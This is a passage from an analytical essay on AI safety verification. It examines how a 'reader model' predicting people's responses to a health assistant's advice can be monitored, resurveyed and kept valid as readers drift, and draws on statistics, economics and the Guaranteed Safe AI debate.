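Katz (2026), in *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt*, got the opposite result. Katz's rule keeps a second copy of the model that learns from new data in every period, and replaces the deployed model once the two differ by an unusual amount. In all 72 simulated combinations of drift and cost, the rule had a lower cost than a calendar-based retraining schedule tuned for the purpose, by 32% on average. A simpler trigger called CUSUM, which adds up excess errors until the total crosses a limit, did almost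 as well.

The difference probably comes from the setup. Katz penalized each refit instead of capping the number of refits, so a false alarm didn't use up one needed later. Katz also tuned the triggers on simulations of the same kinds of drift they would have to detect. Nobody has a long enough record of reader drift to tune triggers this way.

How often refitting pays also depends on what a mistake costs. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add the cost of refitting to the cost of wrong predictions over T periods. Let α be the cost of one refit divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. Let L be the most by which the error rates of two models fitted one period apart can differ. The cheapest schedule then has at most

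T − √(α/L)

refits. Over 12 months, with L = 0.01 and α = 1, no more than two refits can be worthwhile. If each wrong prediction costs a hundred times as much, α is 0.01 and the bound allows eleven. When the errors are safety failures, the price of refitting is therefore seldom a good reason to keep an outdated model.

### When every label is a person's response

In Dasari's simulations, the correct answer arrives right after each prediction and costs nothing. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (V and Ji, 2026) made the answers arrive late in a test on airline delays. But every policy that updated the model was about as accurate as guessing, so the comparison is weak evidence for any of them.

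Checking a reader model's predictions requires answers from people in a survey. A trigger based on the model's errors therefore depends on regular surveys and can't replace them. It can only determine what the developer does after each one. Cheaper signals, such as a change in users' questions or the release of a rival assistant, could bring the next survey forward, but they don't measure how people respond to a message.

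Revalidation therefore needs a fixed schedule, but the developer can use a trigger to decide when to refit. Dasari's warning that triggers can miss gradual change applies here too. Dasari also found that when the classifier learned a little from every new observation, the timing of full refits, and even whether they were done at all, made no practical difference. That finding is less useful here because a reader model that changed with every response would no longer be the model the verifier had used in its proof.

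The delay between an alarm and a replacement also matters. In one of Dasari's settings, a refit took 520 steps but was scheduled every 500, so half of the scheduled refits never happened and the old model kept making predictions. A developer concerned with safety could switch the assistant to a stricter limit as soon as the alarm goes off. Otherwise, the alarm has to go off early enough to leave time for the replacement. If the margin is two points, drift is half a point a month, and surveying readers and replacing the model takes six weeks, the alarm must go off by the time the change reaches 1.25 points.

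### A survey that can identify the cause

A developer can detect that a model has become less accurate without knowing why. In *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) tested their monitoring method on a model that predicts nausea after surgery. Monitoring started in December 2019, and the alarm went off in late 2020. The cause could have been the anesthesia department's new way of giving anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic's effect on which patients had surgery, or the virus's effect on many patients' health.

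A developer can design the survey to separate such causes. It starts with a probe set, a fixed collection of texts that a new sample of readers sees every month. Some of the texts should come in pairs that differ by one line, such as "see a doctor today", with each reader randomly assigned one version. Comparing reactions to the two versions shows whether the line has lost its effect. The developer also has to keep the texts private, because people who have seen them before would no longer give a first reaction.

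The survey should also record each person's exposure to AI, including how long, how often and for what they have used it. The developer can then compare people with similar exposure, such as daily users with other daily users. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) found, in simulations of a hospital model, that checking for overconfident predictions within groups of patients was more likely to reveal a decline in performance than tracking average accuracy. The advantage tended to be larger when the decline was small or affected few patients. But each additional group is another chance for a false alarm, so each group needs a stricter threshold.

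Alongside the new samples, the developer recruits a panel of people who return every month and randomly assigns half of them to go without the assistant. Suppose 3% of each group responds dangerously to a probe text in January. In December, the figure is 7% in the new sample, 6% among panel members with the assistant, and 4% among those without it. The one-point rise among those without the assistant is outside drift. The two-point gap between the halves of the panel is performative drift, caused by the assistant. The remaining one-point gap, between panel members with the assistant and the new sample, is composition change. If every panel member had the assistant, the survey could not separate performative from outside drift.

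Panel members also get used to the questions, and some drop out. Practice should affect both halves of the panel about equally, so it matters less when comparing them. But it can make the whole panel differ from the new sample, and that difference can be mistaken for a change in composition. To check for this, the developer can add members every few months and compare their first answers with those of long-standing members who have similar exposure. The analysis should use averages, since individuals often answer the same question differently by chance.

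### How many people does each wave need?

To detect a change of d in a share p between two equally large waves, each wave needs about

n = 2p(1 − p) · (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, which means that the survey detects a real change of that size four times out of five. For a two-point change from 30%, n is about 8,200. For the early alarm at 1.25 points, it is about 21,000. If the developer wants to detect a two-point change separately in each of four exposure groups, the total is about 33,000.

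Detecting the same absolute change takes fewer people when a response is less common. Distinguishing a 4% rate in one half of the panel from a 6% rate in the other takes about 1,900 people in each half. But for rare harms, much smaller changes matter, and detecting a rise from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000 would take about 470,000 people per wave.

Later surveys can't make up for a small first one. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) proves that the size of the baseline sample limits the power of every detection method that makes no assumptions about the distribution. The same limit applies when comparing percentages between surveys. If the January survey has only 1,000 people, its sampling error is so large that even a December survey of a million people would detect a two-point change from 30% only 28% of the time.

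The January baseline sample has to stay separate from later responses. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) explains that if each month's responses are added to enlarge the baseline, it gradually takes in responses from after a change, and later responses like them then look normal.

Simulated responses can somewhat reduce the number of people needed to detect an outdated model. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to label many cases, and a small number of correct labels to measure and remove that model's average error. A poor labeling model doesn't weaken the guarantee against false alarms. In a test on a question-answering language model, the error rate passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 with correct labels alone, about step 500 with simulated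 labels added, and about step 450 when GPT-4.1 produced the simulated labels.

The better the simulator predicts individuals, the smaller the required sample. With the best weighting in Zhang and colleagues' formula, a correlation of 0.5 between simulated and real responses reduces the sample by at most 25%, and a correlation of 0.3 by at most 9%, or about 700 of the 8,200 people.

### Checking every month without extra false alarms

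The sample sizes above are for a single comparison. A developer who tests a new sample against the 5% rule every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm in a year.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, avoid this by treating the test as a series of bets that the risk is above its limit ε. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. Let z be 1 if a person responds dangerously and 0 if not. Each response multiplies the wealth by

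1 + λ(z − ε),

where λ is the size of the bet, which the bettor has to choose before seeing the response. With ε = 0.05 and λ = 0.4, a dangerous response multiplies the wealth by 1.38 and a safe one by 0.98. If exactly 5% of readers respond dangerously, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 1.38 + 0.95 × 0.98 = 1, so the bettor has no way to gain on average. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the developer checks. If 62 of 1,000 people respond dangerously every month, the wealth grows to 2.8, then 7.7, then 21, and the alarm goes off in the third month.

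A long safe period can delay the alarm. If only 3% of 1,000 people respond dangerously in the first month, the wealth falls to about 0.00005. A rise to 7% would then typically trigger the alarm in the fourth month after the rise instead of the first. Smaller bets during safe periods reduce this problem. So does starting a new bettor every month, which changes the guarantee from a lifetime probability of a false alarm to an average time between false alarms. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) gives the second kind of guarantee, which holds approximately when the baseline is large enough. Its detectors also learn the direction of a change as data come in, which could help if readers start to react in ways the developer didn't anticipate. On three real datasets, these detectors found shifts faster than fixed detectors with the same false-alarm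 level.

Zhang and colleagues test the average risk since monitoring began, which can respond slowly to a sudden rise. If the risk jumped to 8% after ten months at 3%, the average would take seven months to exceed 5%. The test by Timans and colleagues tracks the current risk, so it suits a safety rule better.

### Rejected texts and prevented harms

Readers never see the drafts that the verifier blocks, so ordinary use produces no data on how they would respond to them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes the same problem in lending, where future data may include only the loans that a bank approved. If readers get better at spotting a certain kind of bad advice, the verifier may go on blocking drafts that have become safe, and the logs will contain no evidence of the mistake. A reader model refitted only on approved drafts also has to extrapolate to the rest,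 and the verifier may then start approving drafts that nobody has tested.

The developer can put some rejected texts in the probe set, show them to volunteers as hypothetical cases, and correct the bad advice immediately afterwards. The volunteers' answers may differ from what they would really do, and someone may remember the advice but forget the correction. Sending rejected texts to a random sample of ordinary users would measure real behavior but expose those users to the harm the rule is supposed to prevent.

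Monitoring can also mislead when the reader model prevents the outcome it predicts. If the model predicts trouble, the assistant might offer the person a call with a nurse. When this works, fewer people stay at home than predicted, so the model looks wrong because its prediction led to help. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues gave what seems to be the first analysis of this problem for continuous monitoring. One of their examples is a hospital system whose sepsis warnings lead doctors to give antibiotics that may prevent the sepsis. Judging the system only by untreated patients doesn't solve the problem, because most of them are people it predicted were at low risk.

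Their remedy is to compare untreated patients who had the same predicted risk at different times. This works if, among patients with the same prediction, doctors' treatment decisions are unrelated to how the patients would have fared untreated, or if the bias from any such relationship stays constant over time. In their simulations, detection generally took longer the more doctors trusted the system. An assistant that always acts on the reader model's prediction is like a doctor who trusts the system completely, so it leaves no untreated high-risk readers to compare.

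*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated a model whose alerts raised the probability of treatment by 0.16. Although the model itself did not change, this effect on treatment distorted the measured share of cases it caught by about 40% and the measured share of its alerts that were right by about 65%.

One remedy is to withhold the nurse's call from randomly chosen readers. This removes the bias, but those readers lose a protection, which Ansari and colleagues consider ethically troubling once a tool is part of standard care. In simulations by Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, randomizing sped up detection when the change affected patients under the less common treatment, but slowed it when the change affected those under the more common one. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate the effect of the treatment separately and subtract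 it. This requires data on everything that influences both who gets treated and how they fare, and no test can confirm that the data are complete.

Other methods make fuller use of the data from each randomized trial. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) reweights data from treated people so that it also helps measure how well the model predicts untreated outcomes, which could allow a smaller group without protection. *Just Trial Once* (2025) estimates the effect of a new model from an earlier trial, which could spare the developer a new trial after every refit. This method assumes that a more accurate model never leads to worse outcomes when the action stays the same. Using it for a reader model would also require assuming that people still respond as they did during the trial, which drift makes doubtful.

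### Answers from chatbots and the loss of comparison groups

Survey participants may paste a probe text into a chatbot and submit its answer. Suppose 7% of readers would now stay at home, but 30% of the survey answers come from chatbots that always answer "see a doctor". The measured share who would stay at home is then 0.7 × 7% = 4.9%, so the assistant appears to satisfy the 5% rule. If more participants use chatbots this way every year, readers will seem to be getting more careful.

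Supervised interviews reduce the problem, as does checking what people did instead of what they wrote. Both cost more per person, and people who agree to an interview may not be typical. Banning AI from the survey can also introduce an error, because some people check health advice with a second chatbot at home. It would be better to let them do the same in the survey and record when they do.

People without exposure to AI are also becoming harder to find. Panel members who go without the assistant can still use a rival product or pick up habits from friends who use one. If such exposure has already given them 40% of the assistant's effect, a five-point effect shows up as a three-point difference between the groups. The developer could pay people to avoid all assistants, but those who accept may be unusual, and a few months without AI won't undo years of use.

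Randomizing a single feature of the replies works even if everyone uses AI. For three months, half of the assistant's users could get replies that end with "see a doctor today", while the other half get the same advice in varied wording. If the first half then follow that advice less often in the probe texts, the repetition is the likely cause. Each test covers only one phrase, and some users receive the wording that turns out to be worse.

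## Can a reader model be built to stay valid as readers change?

Surveys can show that a reader model is outdated, but each one takes thousands of people. A developer would need fewer surveys if the model, or the guarantee that relies on it, could tolerate some change in readers. To do this, the developer could model what causes the change, allow for a range of responses, verify only the kinds of claim that change slowly, or let the guarantee expire.

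### Modeling why readers change

Economists faced a version of this problem in the 1970s. They fitted large models to past data and then used them to simulate what new policies would do. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that these simulations could provide no useful information about the policies, however well the models forecast the next few months. The models had the form

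yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ),

where y is the state of the economy, x is policy and ε is chance. The numbers in θ describe how people behave, such as how much of an extra dollar they spend. Forecasters treated θ as fixed. But people decide what to do partly by guessing what the government will do, so a new policy changes θ as well as x.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for buying equipment. Firms have a reason to hurry to use the credit if they expect it to end soon, but not if they think it is permanent. With plausible interest and depreciation rates, a credit that comes and goes could have up to seven times the effect of a permanent one. In a more realistic case, where the credit is off for five years on average and then on for one, it has about 4.5 times the effect.

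For a reader model, the policy is the verifier's rule for approving messages, and θ includes the share of readers who stay at home after the stroke reply, which is 3%. A different rule changes how often people see the line about seeing a doctor, and that can change this share.

Forecasters in Lucas's day adjusted their models to recent errors, much as a developer refits a reader model. Lucas accepted that this works for short-term forecasts. But it doesn't show what a different policy would do, and it can fail immediately when policy changes. For example, if a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, people at once start spending a larger share of what is left after tax.

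Lucas's remedy was to estimate θ as a function of the policy rule. A developer could do something similar by making exposure and trust state variables, which the model updates after every message and uses to predict the next response. Suppose a trial finds that 3% of people stay at home if they haven't seen the line in the past month, 4% if they have seen it ten times and 5% if they have seen it twenty times. A model fitted while the line was rare predicts 3% whatever the assistant does. A model that includes exposure predicts 3.5% if the assistant saves the line for urgent cases, so that people see it five times a month, and 5% if the assistant adds it to every health reply, so that they see it twenty times. The developer could compare the two policies before trying either, and the model would stay accurate as people's exposure changed.

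The trial has to assign exposure at random. Heavy users of Bing Copilot differed from light users from the start, so simply comparing them would confuse the effect of exposure with differences in who seeks it out. Trust is harder to include because some people rely on chatbots they say they don't trust.

The main weakness is predicting the effect of exposure levels that nobody has experienced yet. If a new assistant shows people the line forty times a month, linear extrapolation from the trial results gives 7%, but the true figure could just as well be 5% or 15%. Lucas saw the same limit in assessing a tax credit introduced in 1962. Economists would have to work out what rule firms thought lay behind the credit, which he considered difficult or perhaps impossible because the policy was so new.

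Lucas concluded that people's responses to a policy can be predicted only when they and the forecaster have the same understanding of it, so he preferred rules that governments announce and explain. A developer could similarly tell users exactly when the assistant will send them to a doctor, for example when at least one in fifty people with their symptoms needs urgent care. People who know this rule might respond more steadily than people who have to guess it from experience, a conjecture that a randomized trial could test.

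Grossman writes in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* that Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showed even this remedy is open to Lucas's own critique. If an assistant's developer changes the approval rule whenever readers adapt, those changes follow a larger pattern, and readers may adapt to that too.

### Requiring safety for every plausible response

A developer who can't predict how readers will change can still try to set bounds on how they might. One option, which Dalrymple and colleagues would accept, is a world model that includes a set of possible behaviors for each person, with no indication of which are more likely. The verifier then has to show that the specification holds for every behavior in the set.

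Suppose readers follow wrong advice with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. The verifier has 1,000 drafts. Each draft gives good advice to most of the people who would receive it and wrong advice to the rest. The share who respond dangerously is the share for whom the advice is wrong, multiplied by the probability that they follow it.

| Drafts | Advice is wrong for | Dangerous responses if 0.2 follow it | If 0.5 follow it | If 0.8 follow it |
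|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2% | 0.4% | 1% | 1.6% |
| 300 | 8% | 1.6% | 4% | 6.4% |
| 150 | 15% | 3% | 7.5% | 12% |
| 50 | 40% | 8% | 20% | 32% |

Under the 5% rule, the verifier must use the last column, so it approves 500 drafts and refuses the other 500. If the true probability is 0.2, 950 drafts are safe, and the verifier has refused 450 of them. If the true probability is 0.5, it has refused 300 safe drafts. But the 500 approved drafts stay safe wherever readers move within the range. A model that predicted 0.5 would approve 800 drafts, and 300 of those would break the rule once the probability passed 0.625.

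A wider range stays valid longer but lets the verifier approve fewer drafts. If the probability is 0.5 today and rises by at most 0.02 a month, a range of 0.2 to 0.8 will hold for at least 15 months. A range of 0.4 to 0.6 might hold for only five months, but the verifier could approve 800 drafts, because 0.6 × 8% is 4.8%.

Wide ranges can also rule out good advice. Suppose 10% of the people who would receive "see a doctor today" need urgent care, and the probability that readers follow correct advice is also between 0.2 and 0.8. Up to 8% of recipients might then need care and stay at home, so the verifier rejects the message. It may also have to reject giving no answer, since some people who get no answer will stay at home too. If every option fails, the 5% rule can't be used to choose between them.

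It is unclear how anyone would know that the range is wide enough. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Nora Ammann's defense of the framework, asked how one could construct a set that is sure to contain all of human psychology. Another commenter suggested assuming that people are safe from any message of fewer than N bits, but admitted that nobody knows a good value for N. For health advice, even N = 2 looks too high, because it would allow a one-bit message telling someone either to stay at home or to go to hospital, and the wrong advice can kill.

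### Safety over a series of messages

A message can be harmless by itself and still lead to a situation where harm is hard to avoid. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, give the example of a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot just says "Take a bowl," the child might choose a metal one and later put it in the microwave, so the chatbot should specify a microwave-safe bowl at the start.

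Bajcsy and Fisac borrow their method from the engineering of aircraft and self-driving cars. They treat the conversation as a game against an imaginary opponent who always picks the worst human action that the model allows. The state z is the AI's internal representation of the conversation and the person. A safety margin ℓ(z) is negative if, as far as the AI can tell, the person may have come to harm. The value of a state is

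V(z) = max over AI policies of the min over allowed human behavior of the lowest ℓ at any later time.

If V(z) is zero or more, the AI has some way to continue that avoids harm, whatever the person does within the allowed set. A safety filter uses this idea to check each reply, letting the assistant's normal reply through if a very cautious fallback policy could still keep the person safe afterwards, and replacing it otherwise. Bajcsy and Fisac prove that if the fallback policy can keep the person safe when starting from the initial state, and the person's actions stay within the allowed set, the conversation never reaches a state that the AI classes as harmful.

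The state can include readers' trust. Take the drafts in the table whose advice is wrong for 8% of people. Suppose readers follow that advice with probability 0.5, and each warm, reassuring reply can raise this probability by up to 0.05. Two such replies could raise the dangerous share from 4% to 4.8%, and a third could raise it to 5.2%. If the assistant has to keep giving this kind of advice, the filter blocks the third reply even if it is entirely true. Checking each message separately would miss the problem, because the reassuring reply does no harm by itself.

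The proof depends on the set of human actions it allows, which designers can choose. If they allow every action, hardly any assistant would pass, since no reply can protect someone who might do anything. They can also exclude reckless behavior, such as knowingly doing something harmful. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest sampling possible responses from a language model to help construct the set. That seems risky when readers are changing, because a model trained on last year's data may never produce the response that becomes common next year, and opinions in some simulated panels have changed much less often than those of real people.

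The filter also can't protect people from harm that the AI can't detect or infer. For example, a health assistant seldom learns whether someone went to hospital. Bajcsy and Fisac expect only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which don't rule out rare disasters. When they wrote, engineers had built such filters only for physical systems, such as robots.

### Rules that compare two texts

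Some comparisons have been steadier than absolute judgments. Chatbot Arena's voters kept ranking models in much the same way in 2024 while they rejected more answers, and in Hardt's analysis retraining recovers the ranking by the stable signal but not the absolute values. A developer could therefore verify a comparison, for example that a reply leads to no more dangerous responses than a health service's leaflet about headaches:

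P(danger | reply) ≤ P(danger | leaflet).

A safety specification can take this form, since Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications to include counterfactual queries, which concern what would have happened after a different action, and hyperproperties, which compare several possible runs of a system. They also want a system to be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimizing. An assistant can always satisfy the leaflet rule by sending the leaflet, which is also a fallback when every reply fails the 5% rule.

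The comparison may hold even when the percentages change. Suppose dangerous responses to the reply rise from 3% to 7%, and those to the leaflet from 4% to 8%. The reply is still safer than the leaflet, but it breaks the 5% rule. The leaflet rule alone would allow any level of danger as long as the leaflet was equally dangerous. The developer can solve this by regularly surveying how people respond to the leaflet. If at most 5% respond dangerously to it, and every approved reply is at least as safe, then every approved reply satisfies the 5% rule. The survey would need to cover one text instead of thousands, which makes this the most attractive of these designs if the ranking is stable.

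There is little evidence that a reader model would stay valid as readers change. Arena's votes measure preference, not danger, and even the preference ranking changed in 2023. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbots lost most of their engagement advantage over cold ones within four weeks. A stock phrase that people see every day could also lose its effect faster than a leaflet they seldom read, which would reverse their order.

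Searching for replies that beat the leaflet creates another problem. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, by which a measure that tracks harm well in normal situations can stop tracking it once a system optimizes for the measure. An assistant that searches thousands of drafts for one that scores better than the leaflet will tend to pick drafts whose danger the reader model underestimates. The developer would therefore also have to survey readers on a random sample of approved replies, which would reduce the saving.

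### Guarantees that lapse

If no design keeps a reader model valid indefinitely, the developer can promise less. The limited deployment period that Dalrymple and colleagues propose forces a new check and also reduces the number of future steps the verifier has to reason about. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes an extreme version, the black-box simplex architecture. An advanced controller runs the system while a simpler, more conservative one stands by. The verifier only has to show that for the next two steps or so, the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety. When the verifier can't show this, the simple controller takes over.

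In a health assistant, the simple controller might be a small set of replies written by doctors. But those replies also work only if readers act on them, and people who have learned to skip "see a doctor today" may skip it in a doctor's wording too. The replies may also come too late. If someone with a stroke has already stayed at home for a day, no later message can undo the damage. The simplex design suits systems that stay recoverable for some time before anything irreversible happens, which is not always true of a person reading advice.

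The developer can also limit the guarantee to certain people. Engineers define an operational design domain, the conditions under which they expect a system to be safe. Bajcsy and Fisac explain that for systems that prevent aircraft collisions, this domain includes limits on each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack. For a reader model, it could include only adults whose exposure to AI falls within the range of the validation data, and everyone else would get the doctors' replies. Limiting the guarantee is more honest than extrapolating, but it may exclude the people who rely on AI most, and it excludes more people as exposure grows. If 5% of the remaining readers left the domain every month, only 54% of the original readers would still be in it after a year.

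Limiting the rate of deployment can slow the drift itself. In the example where people who see a line ten times a month stay at home 4% of the time, the developer could show each person the line no more than ten times a month. The developer could also release a new phrase to 1% of users and watch how they respond over several months. Neither measure stops a rival's assistant from using the same phrase in every reply.

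### Can a forecast be right if people react to it?

All these designs assume that a model can correctly predict people whose behavior depends on it. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and a separate paper by Herbert Simon showed that this is possible in principle if the outcome is bounded and changes continuously with the forecast. Let R(P) be the outcome when a forecaster publishes the forecast P. A correct forecast is a fixed point, where P = R(P), such as the 18.75% in the source-checking example with b = −0.6.

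To find the fixed point, the forecaster has to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that forecasters may never learn this. The outcome for a reader model is a share, so it is bounded, but a verifier with a strict 5% limit can make R discontinuous.

Later results are mixed. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in well-behaved models of an economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. But Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, found that if forecasts affect people's outcomes but not their recorded characteristics, an algorithm can always find forecasts that are correct on average, both overall and across a chosen collection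 of statistical tests. The algorithm doesn't need to know R in advance, and R may jump. With the best algorithms, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations.

The algorithm can do this by choosing forecasts at random. In the earlier example, an event happens only if its forecast probability is below 50%, so any single forecast is wrong. But if the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 49.9% and 50%, the event happens half the time, almost exactly as forecast. These forecasts are also useless, because they are always about 50% even though the coin toss determines each outcome. Perdomo proves that forecasts can pass every continuous test of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

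*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) therefore suggests using such forecasts only where there is exactly one fixed point and it is desirable. As with repeated refitting, weak enough feedback ensures that there is only one. The source-checking example has only one fixed point, but it leaves fewer people checking their sources, which is undesirable.

These results answer the claim that people's reactions make correct forecasts impossible. They don't make a reader model last, because they all take R as given, and R changes as people get used to AI. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded, as Palacio-Vera recounts, that the main difficulty lies in private predictions, which are not published and so can't affect the outcome. For a reader model, that would include predicting next year's R.

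### Is a proof about a model worth having?

Andrew Dickson objects more broadly that formal verification can at best produce guarantees about rough approximations of the world, over short periods. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes one of his examples, in which engineers verified the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars but had no proof that the landing itself would succeed. Dickson does not expect anyone to build a chatbot with a proof that it will never misinform people.

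Ammann agrees that the guarantees concern a model, but replies that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without giving the exact temperature. Dickson had argued that predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating a whole human body. Ammann answers that it would be enough to check whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. Such a check would also reject some useful gene therapies, just as the verifier in the table rejects useful drafts. Ammann also repeats the argument of Dalrymple and colleagues that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that using a model at least makes them explicit.

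One such assumption for a reader model could be that readers follow wrong advice with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. Critics can test this assumption once the developer has stated it, but it may still be false. How people will respond to a chatbot in two years' time has no limit comparable to the one chemistry places on what a protein can do to a cell membrane.

Ammann concedes much of this. The same post says that the approach is not promising for making chatbots safe, because natural language is too open to specify safety formally. It also says the approach is less suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions, unless something like the law of large numbers smooths them out. Large numbers only smooth out differences that are independent of one another, which limits how much they help with the 5% rule. Among 100,000 readers, chance alone would seldom move a 5% share by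 more than about 0.14 points. But drift can move many people in the same direction, so a rise from 3% to 7% is just as large among a million readers as among a thousand.

A critic who attended the workshop where the framework's paper was drafted complained in a comment on the post that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite the urgent need to make current and near-future AI safe to argue that guarantees are important. A reader model for an assistant that can say anything to anyone is far from those closed domains, though one that covers a few hundred fixed replies about headaches, for adults with known exposure to AI, is much closer.
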